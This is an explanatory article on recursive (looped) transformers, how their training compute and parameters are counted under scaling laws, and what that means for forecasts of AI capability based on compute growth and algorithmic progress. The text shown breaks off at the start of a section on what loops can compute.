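# Recursive transformers and the scaling trends behind AI forecasts

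## What a recursive transformer is and how its size and cost are counted

A recursive transformer is a language model that sends each piece of text through the same block of layers several times before it produces an output. The repetition makes the model deeper without adding weights to store. Researchers also call the design a looped, recurrent-depth or depth-recurrent transformer. The idea dates from 2018 and drew wide attention in 2026, after reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses it. The design matters for forecasting because many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate the growth of training compute, parameter counts and training data. An ordinary transformer's training compute can be estimated closely from its parameter count and the amount of training data. A recursive transformer's compute also depends on how many times the layers repeat, so a design that saves parameters may not save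 any compute.

### Tokens, layers, parameters and FLOPs

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the English training text used in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026), 10 million words came to roughly 13 million tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. Each vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

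Validation loss measures how poorly those probabilities predict text kept out of training. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. Lower is better. A loss of 2.2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% on the right token.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and most of them sit in matrices inside the layers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a simple count for a standard transformer: N ≈ 12 × layers × width². They leave out the embedding tables that translate tokens into vectors. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a token through the model costs about 2N arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight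 should change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes 6N per token, and over D training tokens:

C ≈ 6ND

The formula leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another in the attention step, which involves no parameters. Kaplan and colleagues show that this computation is a small part of the total when the model's width is well above a twelfth of the context length. Studies also differ in what they include in N: Kaplan and colleagues exclude embeddings, while the later Chinchilla study includes them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains.

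### Running the same layers again

In an ordinary transformer every layer has its own weights, and each token passes through each layer once. The usual recursive design splits the stack into three parts. A few opening layers run once and prepare the input. A shared middle block then runs r times, each time taking its own previous output as input. A few closing layers run once and produce the prediction. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of the field, write the general form as

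h₀ = P(x), hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ), ŷ = G(h_r)

where P stands for the opening layers, F for the shared block and G for the closing layers. The weights inside F stay the same from loop to loop. Only the vector h changes.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, built a family of models on this plan, with two opening layers, two closing layers and a middle block that always accounts for 16 layer computations. At r = 4, the block has four layers and runs four times, so a token passes through 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20 layers, which is the model's effective depth. Before every loop, a small extra layer combines the current vector with the output of the opening layers, so the block keeps access to the original input. When Schwethelm and colleagues removed this connection, training failed, with a loss of 7.40 nats against 2.79 for the normal version.

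Some models depart from this plan by having no separate opening and closing layers and repeating the whole stack. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines its models this way, so a model run with one loop is an ordinary transformer. Nanbeige 4.2, a model with downloadable weights described by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, runs a 22-layer stack twice. It is 44 layers deep and needs the storage of a 22-layer model but nearly twice the computation. Other designs relax the sharing slightly by giving each loop a few small corrections of its own.

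Early work on weight sharing had several motives. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) wanted models that could learn step-by-step procedures, since ordinary transformers failed at tasks as simple as copying strings longer than those in training. They applied one shared transformation repeatedly to all positions at once, and added an optional rule that let the number of steps differ between tokens. On a set of small question-answering tasks, the average number of steps rose from 2.3 when the answer depended on one fact to 3.8 when it depended on three. In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) wanted to reduce memory use. They used one set of layer weights throughout a version of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and also shrank its embedding table. Together, these changes cut a model from 334 million parameters to 18 million. *Deep Equilibrium Models*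 (2019) extended weight sharing to an infinitely deep network whose vector settles at a fixed point. Settling is not guaranteed, however, and Lan and colleagues found that the vectors in ALBERT oscillated.

### What a loop costs

To count the cost of a recursive transformer, split its unique parameters N into those that each token uses once, N_once, and those in the shared block, N_rec. Storage depends on N_once + N_rec. Arithmetic depends on how often each weight does its work:

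C ≈ 6(N_once + r·N_rec)D

A recursive transformer with a width of 2,048 might have two opening layers, two closing layers and a shared block of four layers. By the count of Kaplan and colleagues, each layer has 12 × 2,048², or about 50 million, parameters, so the single-use layers and the shared block have 200 million each, and the model stores 400 million. If the shared block runs four times (r = 4), processing each token takes as much arithmetic as 200 + 4 × 200 = 1,000 million single-use parameters would. Training therefore takes 6 billion FLOPs per token, the same as for an ordinary 20-layer model of that width with a billion parameters, and two and a half times as much as for an ordinary model with 400 million. Compared with the billion-parameter model, the recursive model saves only the memory needed to store its weights, which take up 0.8 gigabytes instead of 2 at two bytes per parameter.

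The figures in *LoopMTP* (2026) fit this formula. Its looped models use 2.49 times as many FLOPs as a non-looped model of the same size at three loops, and 7.05 times as many at nine. Each extra loop therefore adds about three-quarters of the non-looped model's FLOPs, which matches the formula if three-quarters of the computation is in the shared part.

The formula assumes that training runs both the forward and the backward pass through every loop. Some developers use truncated backpropagation, which skips the backward pass for the early loops. This reduces the compute for each of those loops from 6·N_rec to 2·N_rec per token, and in the setup of Schwethelm and colleagues it cut training compute per token by about 30%. It doesn't reduce the compute needed to use the trained model, because every loop still has to run. Loops can also take up memory that the parameter count doesn't include.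 While generating text, a transformer stores data about earlier tokens (the KV cache) for each layer it executes, so in the usual implementation every extra loop enlarges the cache.

### The Chinchilla law and compute-optimal training

Knowing what a model costs leaves open how good it will be. The standard tool for that is a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. It usually goes by the name of their largest model, Chinchilla:

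L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

L is the loss. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, N, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens, D. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experimental results. The second and third terms shrink as N and D grow, but with diminishing returns.

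A developer with a fixed budget C has to divide it, since 6ND = C means that a larger model gets fewer tokens. The division with the lowest loss is compute-optimal. To find it, substitute D = C/(6N) into the law and set the derivative with respect to N to zero, which gives

αA·N^(−α) = βB·D^(−β)

At the optimum, one percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one percent more tokens. Solving for N and D shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). In practice α and β are close, so model size and token count both grow roughly as the square root of compute, and their ratio hardly changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the case α ≈ 0.35 and B ≈ 2.85A. The ratio is then 2.85^(1/0.35), or about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the common rule of thumb.

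Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers had been building models too large for their training data. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same compute and beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to a learning-rate schedule that was not matched to the length of each training run. A scaling law can therefore look very regular and still lead developers to divide a large compute budget badly between model size and data.

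*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the fitted values of the Chinchilla constants and their confidence intervals. It also notes that other teams have reproduced the main result, that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers deliberately train a small model on far more than the optimal 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run.

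In an ordinary transformer, N represents both how much the model can store and, through 6ND, how much compute each token takes. In a recursive transformer, N can't represent both, because looping increases the compute per token without adding parameters. The scaling law also has no term for the number of loops, r.

### Equal parameters and equal compute

Recursive models can therefore be compared with ordinary ones in two ways. In an equal-parameter comparison, both models have the same number of unique parameters and are usually trained on the same tokens, so the recursive model uses more compute. In an equal-compute comparison, both get the same amount of training compute, so the recursive model needs a smaller block, narrower layers or fewer tokens to offset the compute used by its loops.

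The worked example shows how the same model can win the first and lose the second. Schwethelm and colleagues estimate that with four loops, a model storing about 410 million parameters reaches the loss of an ordinary 580-million-parameter model trained on the same tokens, at the training cost of a billion-parameter one. They also fitted the Chinchilla law to their ordinary models, with E = 1.56, A = 58, α = 0.251, B = 150 and β = 0.267. Putting these constants and the 580-million equivalence into the law gives approximate losses for four ways of training:

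| Model | Unique parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | Calculated loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 400 million | 20 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.23 |
| Recursive, r = 4 | 400 million | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.19 |
| Ordinary | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.15 |
| Ordinary | 400 million | 50 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.17 |

The experiments constrain A and B only loosely, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the decimals. The recursive model performs better than the ordinary model of its own size but worse than the billion-parameter model that uses the same compute. Perhaps more tellingly, it also performs worse than the model in the last row, which has the same unique parameters and the same compute but uses the extra compute on more text instead of more loops. That option requires more text to be available. Gülbahar and colleagues looped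 their models because they had capped the data at 10 to 100 million words, and they state that compute efficiency was not their goal.

Schwethelm and colleagues use a fitted exponent, φ, to summarise how much a repeated layer is worth relative to a new one. At the same width, effective depth and number of tokens, a recursive model can match an ordinary one only if running a layer again helps as much as adding a new one, and it can do better only if the repeat helps more.

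Experiments have shown this reversal since at least 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues tested several forms of parameter reuse. They found recursive transformers slightly better than standard ones at equal parameter count and slightly worse at equal compute. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reports similar results for a newer design. It finds that the best number of loops depends on whether one counts stored parameters or training FLOPs, and that distinct layers generally give better quality for the same compute when there is room to store more parameters. The difference at equal compute can be very small. In *Truncate or Not?* (2026), models with two loops came within 0.008 nats of non-looped models at equal compute, with each model at its best size and token count, and had 27–32% fewer non-embedding parameters. With 8% more compute, the looped model did better.

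Whether a looped model does better than a standard one at equal compute can depend on whether the test is general text prediction or reasoning. Le and colleagues discuss an experiment by Saunshi and colleagues that compared a 12-layer block run twice with a model of 24 distinct layers, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. Both had an effective depth of 24 layers, so they used about the same compute. The looped model's loss on text prediction was about 0.065 nats higher, but it scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for the standard model.

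A "parameter-efficient" recursive model can need more computation than the ordinary model it matches. Zhu and colleagues report that their models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, run for four loops, match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. This saves storage, but the looped models do about as much arithmetic per token as ordinary models with 5.6 and 10.4 billion parameters. Similarly, the largest version of ALBERT, from 2019, beat BERT-large with about 70% of the parameters but went through training data about three times more slowly.

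Models that match on one resource can still differ on others, so some researchers now try to match several at once. *SMELT* (2026) compares looped and ordinary models with closely matched total parameters, FLOPs per token and KV cache. It uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the parameters, so storage and compute can be adjusted separately. One of its looped models has 12 layers and runs the middle six twice, which makes 18 layer computations where the ordinary model has 12. To offset the extra six, the researchers narrowed the model from a width of 1,280 to 1,056. A layer's compute grows with the square of its width, so this cuts the compute per layer by about a third and keeps the total almost the same as the ordinary model's.

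## What forecasts of AI capability assume about compute, parameters and data

Most forecasters of AI capability estimate how much training compute developers will have in a given year and what a model trained with that much compute will be able to do. A method that saves compute therefore changes their forecasts directly. Few forecasters care how many parameters a model stores, so a method that saves only storage hardly changes the forecasts. Parameters and data still matter because some forecasters use them to estimate how much compute an advanced AI would need, and because researchers fitted the scaling laws behind many forecasts to ordinary transformers, in which parameters and compute per token rise together.

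### Estimating how much compute is enough

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (TAI stands for transformative AI). Cotra used the human brain to estimate how many FLOPs an equally capable model would need for one forward pass. She derived a parameter count from the FLOPs, which works for ordinary transformers but not for recursive ones. She then used a scaling law to estimate how much training data a model of that size would need, and multiplied the FLOPs per pass by the number of passes to get the training compute. She also estimated how much this requirement would fall over time as algorithms improved. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives her median date for TAI as 2050.

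Later forecasters kept the general method. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model took the compute requirement from Cotra's approach and added a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. With Davidson's own settings, it gave 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that updated inputs bring the median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. In its Direct Approach, the research group Epoch AI used scaling laws instead of the brain to put a bound on the compute needed to train a transformative model. Investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress then determine when developers can afford that much compute.

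### How fast training compute is growing

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: fourfold to sixfold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same rate and calculates that, if it held until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's.

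Five years of growth at 5× a year comes to a factor of 3,125, compared with 243 at 3× and 98 at 2.5×. There are good reasons to expect one of the lower rates. In a 2025 podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI argued that part of the fivefold growth had come from training models for longer, and that the rate would otherwise be between 2.5× and 3×. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

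Chip supply is another reason to expect growth in compute to slow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than this by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out that once they hold most of the supply, their computing power can grow only as fast as the supply does. The dashboard's fivefold rate is an average since 2020, so it could stay near that level for some time after a slowdown began.

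Analysts can estimate a model's training compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, or from its parameters (N) and training tokens (D) with the formula 6ND. The first method includes the compute used by loops, but the second would miss it unless the developer disclosed the number of loops, r.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Better methods let developers reach a given level of performance with less compute. This is called "algorithmic progress", though the name is slightly misleading because Epoch AI also includes gains from better training data. Forecasters treat the reduction as equivalent to having more compute. If developers have five times as much physical compute as last year and need a third as much for any given result, their effective compute is 15 times as large.

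Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, give this idea a precise form. They start from the Chinchilla law and replace N and D with effective quantities that grow over time:

N_eff = N·exp(a(Y − Y₀)), D_eff = D·exp(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which models become more efficient in their use of parameters and data, respectively. Effective parameters double every T_N = ln 2/a years, and effective data every T_D = ln 2/b. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add, and effective compute doubles every 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D) years. Fitting this to language models from 2012 to 2023 gives a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). The compute needed for a given result therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year (interval 1.8 to 6.3).

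Estimates from other kinds of data are mostly higher. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the cost of running models on benchmarks and finds that the price of a given score has fallen by 5 to 10 times a year. After restricting the data to open models, to limit the effect of competition, and dividing out cheaper hardware, it attributes about 3× a year to algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale and estimates about 6×. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach a given benchmark score. Its weighted average is 60× a year and its median 16×. These rates are a poor guide to progress at the frontier because they apply to developers catching up with an existing capability, who can sometimes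 train on the output of stronger models.

At the low end, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) ran experiments on individual methods and could account for about 2.1× a year of the historical gain in algorithmic efficiency.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Range or period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 4–6× (90% interval), since 2020 | Epoch AI |
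| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic progress, from text prediction | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95% interval), 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues |
| Algorithmic progress, rebuilt from experiments | 2.1× | 2012–2023 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Algorithmic progress, from benchmark prices | 3× | open models only | *The Price of Progress* |
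| Algorithmic progress, from benchmark scores | 6× | recent models | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |

The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows 2–6× a year, which seems a fair summary. Combined with 5× annual growth in physical compute, this means effective compute grows 10–30× a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 10× and calls this conservative.

### From compute to capability

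To predict from effective compute when AI will reach some capability, a forecaster needs a measure of capability that rises steadily. The most popular is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the professionals take. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%. For GPT-5 it was about two hours and 17 minutes.

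METR plots models' time horizons against their release dates and fits an exponential, without using compute, parameters or data. In January 2026 it put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole period and 130.8 days for models since 2023, or growth of about 3.6× and 6.9× a year. The measure is nearing its limit, since METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are also less messy than most paid work, and AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

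A trend in calendar time still depends on whatever has been pushing it up. If that is compute, the trend should bend when compute growth slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) works this out with a simple equation for the level of algorithms, A:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

E is the compute that developers use for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate stays constant only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, so in the long run the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E. If the growth rate of experimental compute halves, the rate of algorithmic progress eventually halves too. A slowdown in compute growth therefore slows AI progress both directly and through slower improvement in algorithms. The equation leaves out researchers, human or artificial, which is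 a strong assumption because it rules out AI systems that speed up progress by doing research on a fixed stock of chips.

The AI Futures Project's model includes both compute and research labour. It forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the December 2025 version, the forecasters chose a time horizon to represent this milestone and extrapolated METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute reaching it would take. They then simulated how fast effective compute would grow, accounting for limits on chips and investment and for AI systems that speed up research. Users can choose whether time horizons in the model grow faster than exponentially.

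Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, so the AI Futures Project's update for the second quarter of 2026 added two other ways of setting the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters trust most, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI currently doubles programmers' speed, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a speed-up of 20×. The speed-up minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The full model adjusts this for changes in the growth of effective compute. All three methods gave similar dates, although the same few people chose the inputs to each.

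These forecasts change for reasons that have little to do with architecture. In December 2025, changes to how the model represents automated research moved its dates three to five years later, a larger shift than any new evidence had caused. By the time of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Data gets much less attention than compute in these forecasts. The AI Futures Project's model doesn't represent the supply of data separately, and implicitly assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, makes his personal forecast later than the model's partly because data might be scarcer than this assumption implies. This gap matters for recursive models because limited data is one of the main reasons to use them.

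The forecasters measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They model it as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. But they write that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

### A change of constant or a change of exponent

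Most of these forecasts share an assumption about what happens when someone invents a better architecture. It is easiest to see with the Chinchilla law. If a developer always divides compute between parameters and data in the best way, the law reduces to

L − E = K·C^(−γ)

where L − E is the part of the loss that training can remove and γ = αβ/(α + β). With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, γ is about 0.15.

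A new architecture could lower K and leave γ alone. Suppose an old method has constants K₁ and γ₁ and a new one has K₂ and γ₂. The compute multiplier M is the factor by which the old method's compute must exceed the new method's to reach the same loss. Setting the two losses equal gives

M(C) = (K₁/K₂)^(1/γ₁) · C^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1)

where C is the compute used with the new method. If the exponents are equal, C drops out and M is the same for a small experiment and for the largest training run in the world. With γ at 0.15, cutting K by 10% is worth a doubling of compute. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, the whole line moves sideways and keeps its slope.

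If γ₂ is larger than γ₁, M grows with C, so the new architecture may show little advantage in a small test but have a multiplier in the hundreds at the frontier. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with an algorithm that gives a 2× multiplier at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 1,000× at 10²⁵. Measuring a multiplier that changes with scale takes experiments at many scales, rather than the single experiment that is enough for a constant one, and even then a forecaster has to trust the extrapolation.

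A forecaster who multiplies physical compute by a steady yearly gain relies on the first case. Cotra and the builders of the later models converted algorithmic progress into compute this way. The gain can be steady even if some inventions are large. The trend already includes the average effect of past inventions, so a new one should change a forecast only if its effect is larger than the gain the trend predicts. But the forecaster does assume that inventions arrive often enough to make a smooth curve and that none of them changes its slope.

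Progress has already departed from a single smooth curve once. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three, including METR's time horizon. Two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This shows that a new method can change the slope of a capability trend, but it is weak evidence about the effects of layers and weights, because reasoning models also used more reinforcement learning and more compute at the time of use.

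### What earlier changes of architecture did

Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress from 231 language models with published or newly measured results on text from Wikipedia and the *Wall Street Journal*. They compared about 90 versions of their formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the others. The version they prefer has the same exponents in every year, so it treats all progress as a change in the constants. Versions that let the exponents vary from year to year explained 88–91% of the variation in the left-out results, compared with about 91% for the preferred version. The data are too noisy to show whether progress changes the constants or the exponents, so the choice between them is mostly an assumption.

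Their trend, extended over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, implies a gain of about 22,000×. Nobody has observed a gain of that size directly, and Ho and colleagues warn against concluding from it that very small models could now match large ones. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, and they attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to scale. Developers also usually introduced better methods and larger models at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's (2025) argument that correcting for this could lower the estimated progress about tenfold.

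Ho and colleagues also estimated the transformer's contribution. They compared 103 transformers with 127 other models, mostly older recurrent networks that read text one token at a time, and estimated that the new architecture provided a multiplier of 7.2× (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. However, their formula represents the transformer as a fixed percentage reduction in loss, so it can't capture an advantage that grows with scale, and their estimate hardly differs between budgets of 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOPs.

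Gundlach and colleagues tested whether they could reproduce the 22,000× efficiency gain in experiments. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its improvements with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than 2× in compute. Their effects also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from an older network to a transformer, predicted 21.7×, while the combined changes produced 7.9×. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, such as better data, the total gain at small scale was less than 100×.

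They then tested whether the gains depend on scale. They trained three families of models on web text: modern transformers, transformers with the main improvements since 2017 removed, and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before the transformer. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. After tuning the learning rate for each family, they fitted the power law L − E = K·C^(−γ) to the best results at each level of compute:

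| Family | Fitted exponent γ |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |
| Transformer without the later improvements | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

The improvements since 2017 barely changed the exponent, but the move from LSTMs to transformers changed it a lot. With the LSTM and transformer exponents, the formula for M gives C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The measured advantage grew from 7.9× at an adjusted loss of 3.4 nats to 29× at 2.5 nats. Extrapolating to 2017 compute budgets gives about 77×.

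The second scale-dependent change was the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' recommended division of compute between parameters and data to Hoffmann and colleagues'. It changed neither the model's layers nor the exponent of the best achievable loss. Kaplan and colleagues' advice was close to optimal for models of the size they had tested, but it became more wasteful as budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting it gave a 3.7× gain in efficiency at a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, assuming that developers had followed each recommendation in turn. Adding the smaller improvements brings their total to 3,360×. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the logarithm of that total.

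The estimate extrapolates from much smaller models. By the formula 6ND, their largest transformers used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and the 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times larger. When they varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction and held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune transformers at scale and hardly any time on large LSTMs, which could make the LSTM exponent look worse than it is. But the tests used sequences of only 128 tokens, which could understate the transformers' advantage, since it tends to be largest on long texts. I would put little weight on the figure of 3,360×. The finding that the two exponents differ is better supported, since Droppo and Elibol had already found steeper scaling for transformers in models of speech.

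If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress partly measures the growth of compute. Someone who trains the same transformer design with more compute each year will appear to make rapid algorithmic progress if the baseline is an LSTM. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but keeps a constant advantage of about 2× over ordinary transformers. Slower growth in compute would then slow algorithmic progress even if researchers kept inventing at the same pace.

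One past change of exponent doesn't make another likely. Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little change in exponents across architectures and training methods. Gundlach and colleagues, who cite both papers, found the same for transformers since 2017. It is reasonable to assume by default that a modification of the transformer changes the constant rather than the exponent, and to expect anyone who reports a better exponent to show it over a wide range of compute.

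An older study, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), compared ten architectures, including two that share weights by reusing their layers, Universal Transformer and ALBERT. The researchers trained over 100 models, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, for the same number of steps on the same web text, then fine-tuned them on 17 language-understanding tasks. For each architecture, they fitted one straight line to performance against FLOPs and another to performance against parameters. A steeper slope means that the architecture gains more from scaling up.

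| Architecture | Text prediction, by FLOPs | Text prediction, by parameters | Later tasks, by FLOPs | Later tasks, by parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Universal Transformer | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| ALBERT | 0.08 | 0.13 | −0.12 | −0.21 |

On text prediction, the ordinary transformer had the steepest slope by FLOPs, and the Universal Transformer had the steepest by parameters. So the reversal between equal compute and equal parameters appears in the slopes as well as in single comparisons. In one comparison, the Universal Transformer had 127 million parameters and the ordinary transformer had 223 million, but the Universal Transformer used 1.8 times the FLOPs and had a higher loss, 1.91 nats against 1.75. ALBERT got worse on the later tasks as it grew.

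These slopes are weak evidence about exponents. Each recursive architecture's slope is fitted to only three or four model sizes, and Tay and colleagues didn't adjust the amount of training data to the size of the model, as Hoffmann and colleagues would recommend. Their version of ALBERT also shared weights between the encoder and decoder, which may explain some of its poor results. Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, had a slope of only 0.23 on text prediction by FLOPs. Tay and colleagues partly attribute this to a badly scaled largest model, and mixture-of-experts designs have since become common in large language models.

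The Universal Transformer result also concerns width more than depth. Tay and colleagues first tried to scale the model by adding loops, but the extra FLOPs did not improve its performance. They then fixed the number of loops at three and made the shared layers much wider, up to 32,768 units in the feed-forward step. The slopes in the table therefore come from models that grew in width while r stayed the same.

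## Theory and synthetic tests of whether reasoning needs depth or parameters

Predicting text takes both factual knowledge and reasoning, so a single loss figure can hide the benefit of a method that helps with only one of them. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that looping is such a method. In their view, many reasoning problems take a long series of steps, which requires a deep model, but the steps are similar enough for the same few layers to carry out all of them. If they are right, a recursive transformer can match a much larger ordinary one on reasoning, which would save parameters but not compute.

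### Addition, hops and synthetic maths

Saunshi and colleagues first trained small transformers on tasks that need many steps but little knowledge. On each task, they compared a block of k layers run L times with two ordinary models, one with k layers (the same number of parameters) and one with kL layers (the same compute).

In the addition task, the model adds as many as 32 three-digit numbers and gives the total without writing out intermediate steps. In p-hop induction, it reads a sequence of 256 letters from a four-letter alphabet and starts hopping from the last one. To make a hop, it finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the letter it is on and moves to the letter just after that occurrence. After p hops, it outputs the letter it has reached. The synthetic maths task copies the structure of school word problems, with quantities that depend on one another, and uses arithmetic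 modulo 7.

| Task | Ordinary deep model | One layer, run once | One layer, looped to the same depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 24 numbers | 100.0% (12 layers) | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Adding 32 numbers | 100.0% (12 layers) | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| 16 hops | 99.9% (6 layers) | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| 32 hops | 99.6% (6 layers) | 49.0% | 99.5% |
| Synthetic maths | 73.2% (8 layers) | 24.5% | 73.2% |

A single layer run 12 times adds almost as well as 12 distinct layers with 12 times the parameters, even on sums of 24 numbers, a length that was not in the training data. On the maths task, accuracy rises with the number of loops, from 24.5% with one to 52.3% with two, 69.9% with four and 73.2% with eight.

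At equal compute, the looped and ordinary models perform equally well, although the looped ones have 6 to 12 times fewer parameters. The tasks suit a small block unusually well because solving them takes only a few rules. For addition, Saunshi and colleagues report the best of three training runs because they wanted to know what the models could express, so the figures don't show how reliably training succeeds.

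### What loops can compute

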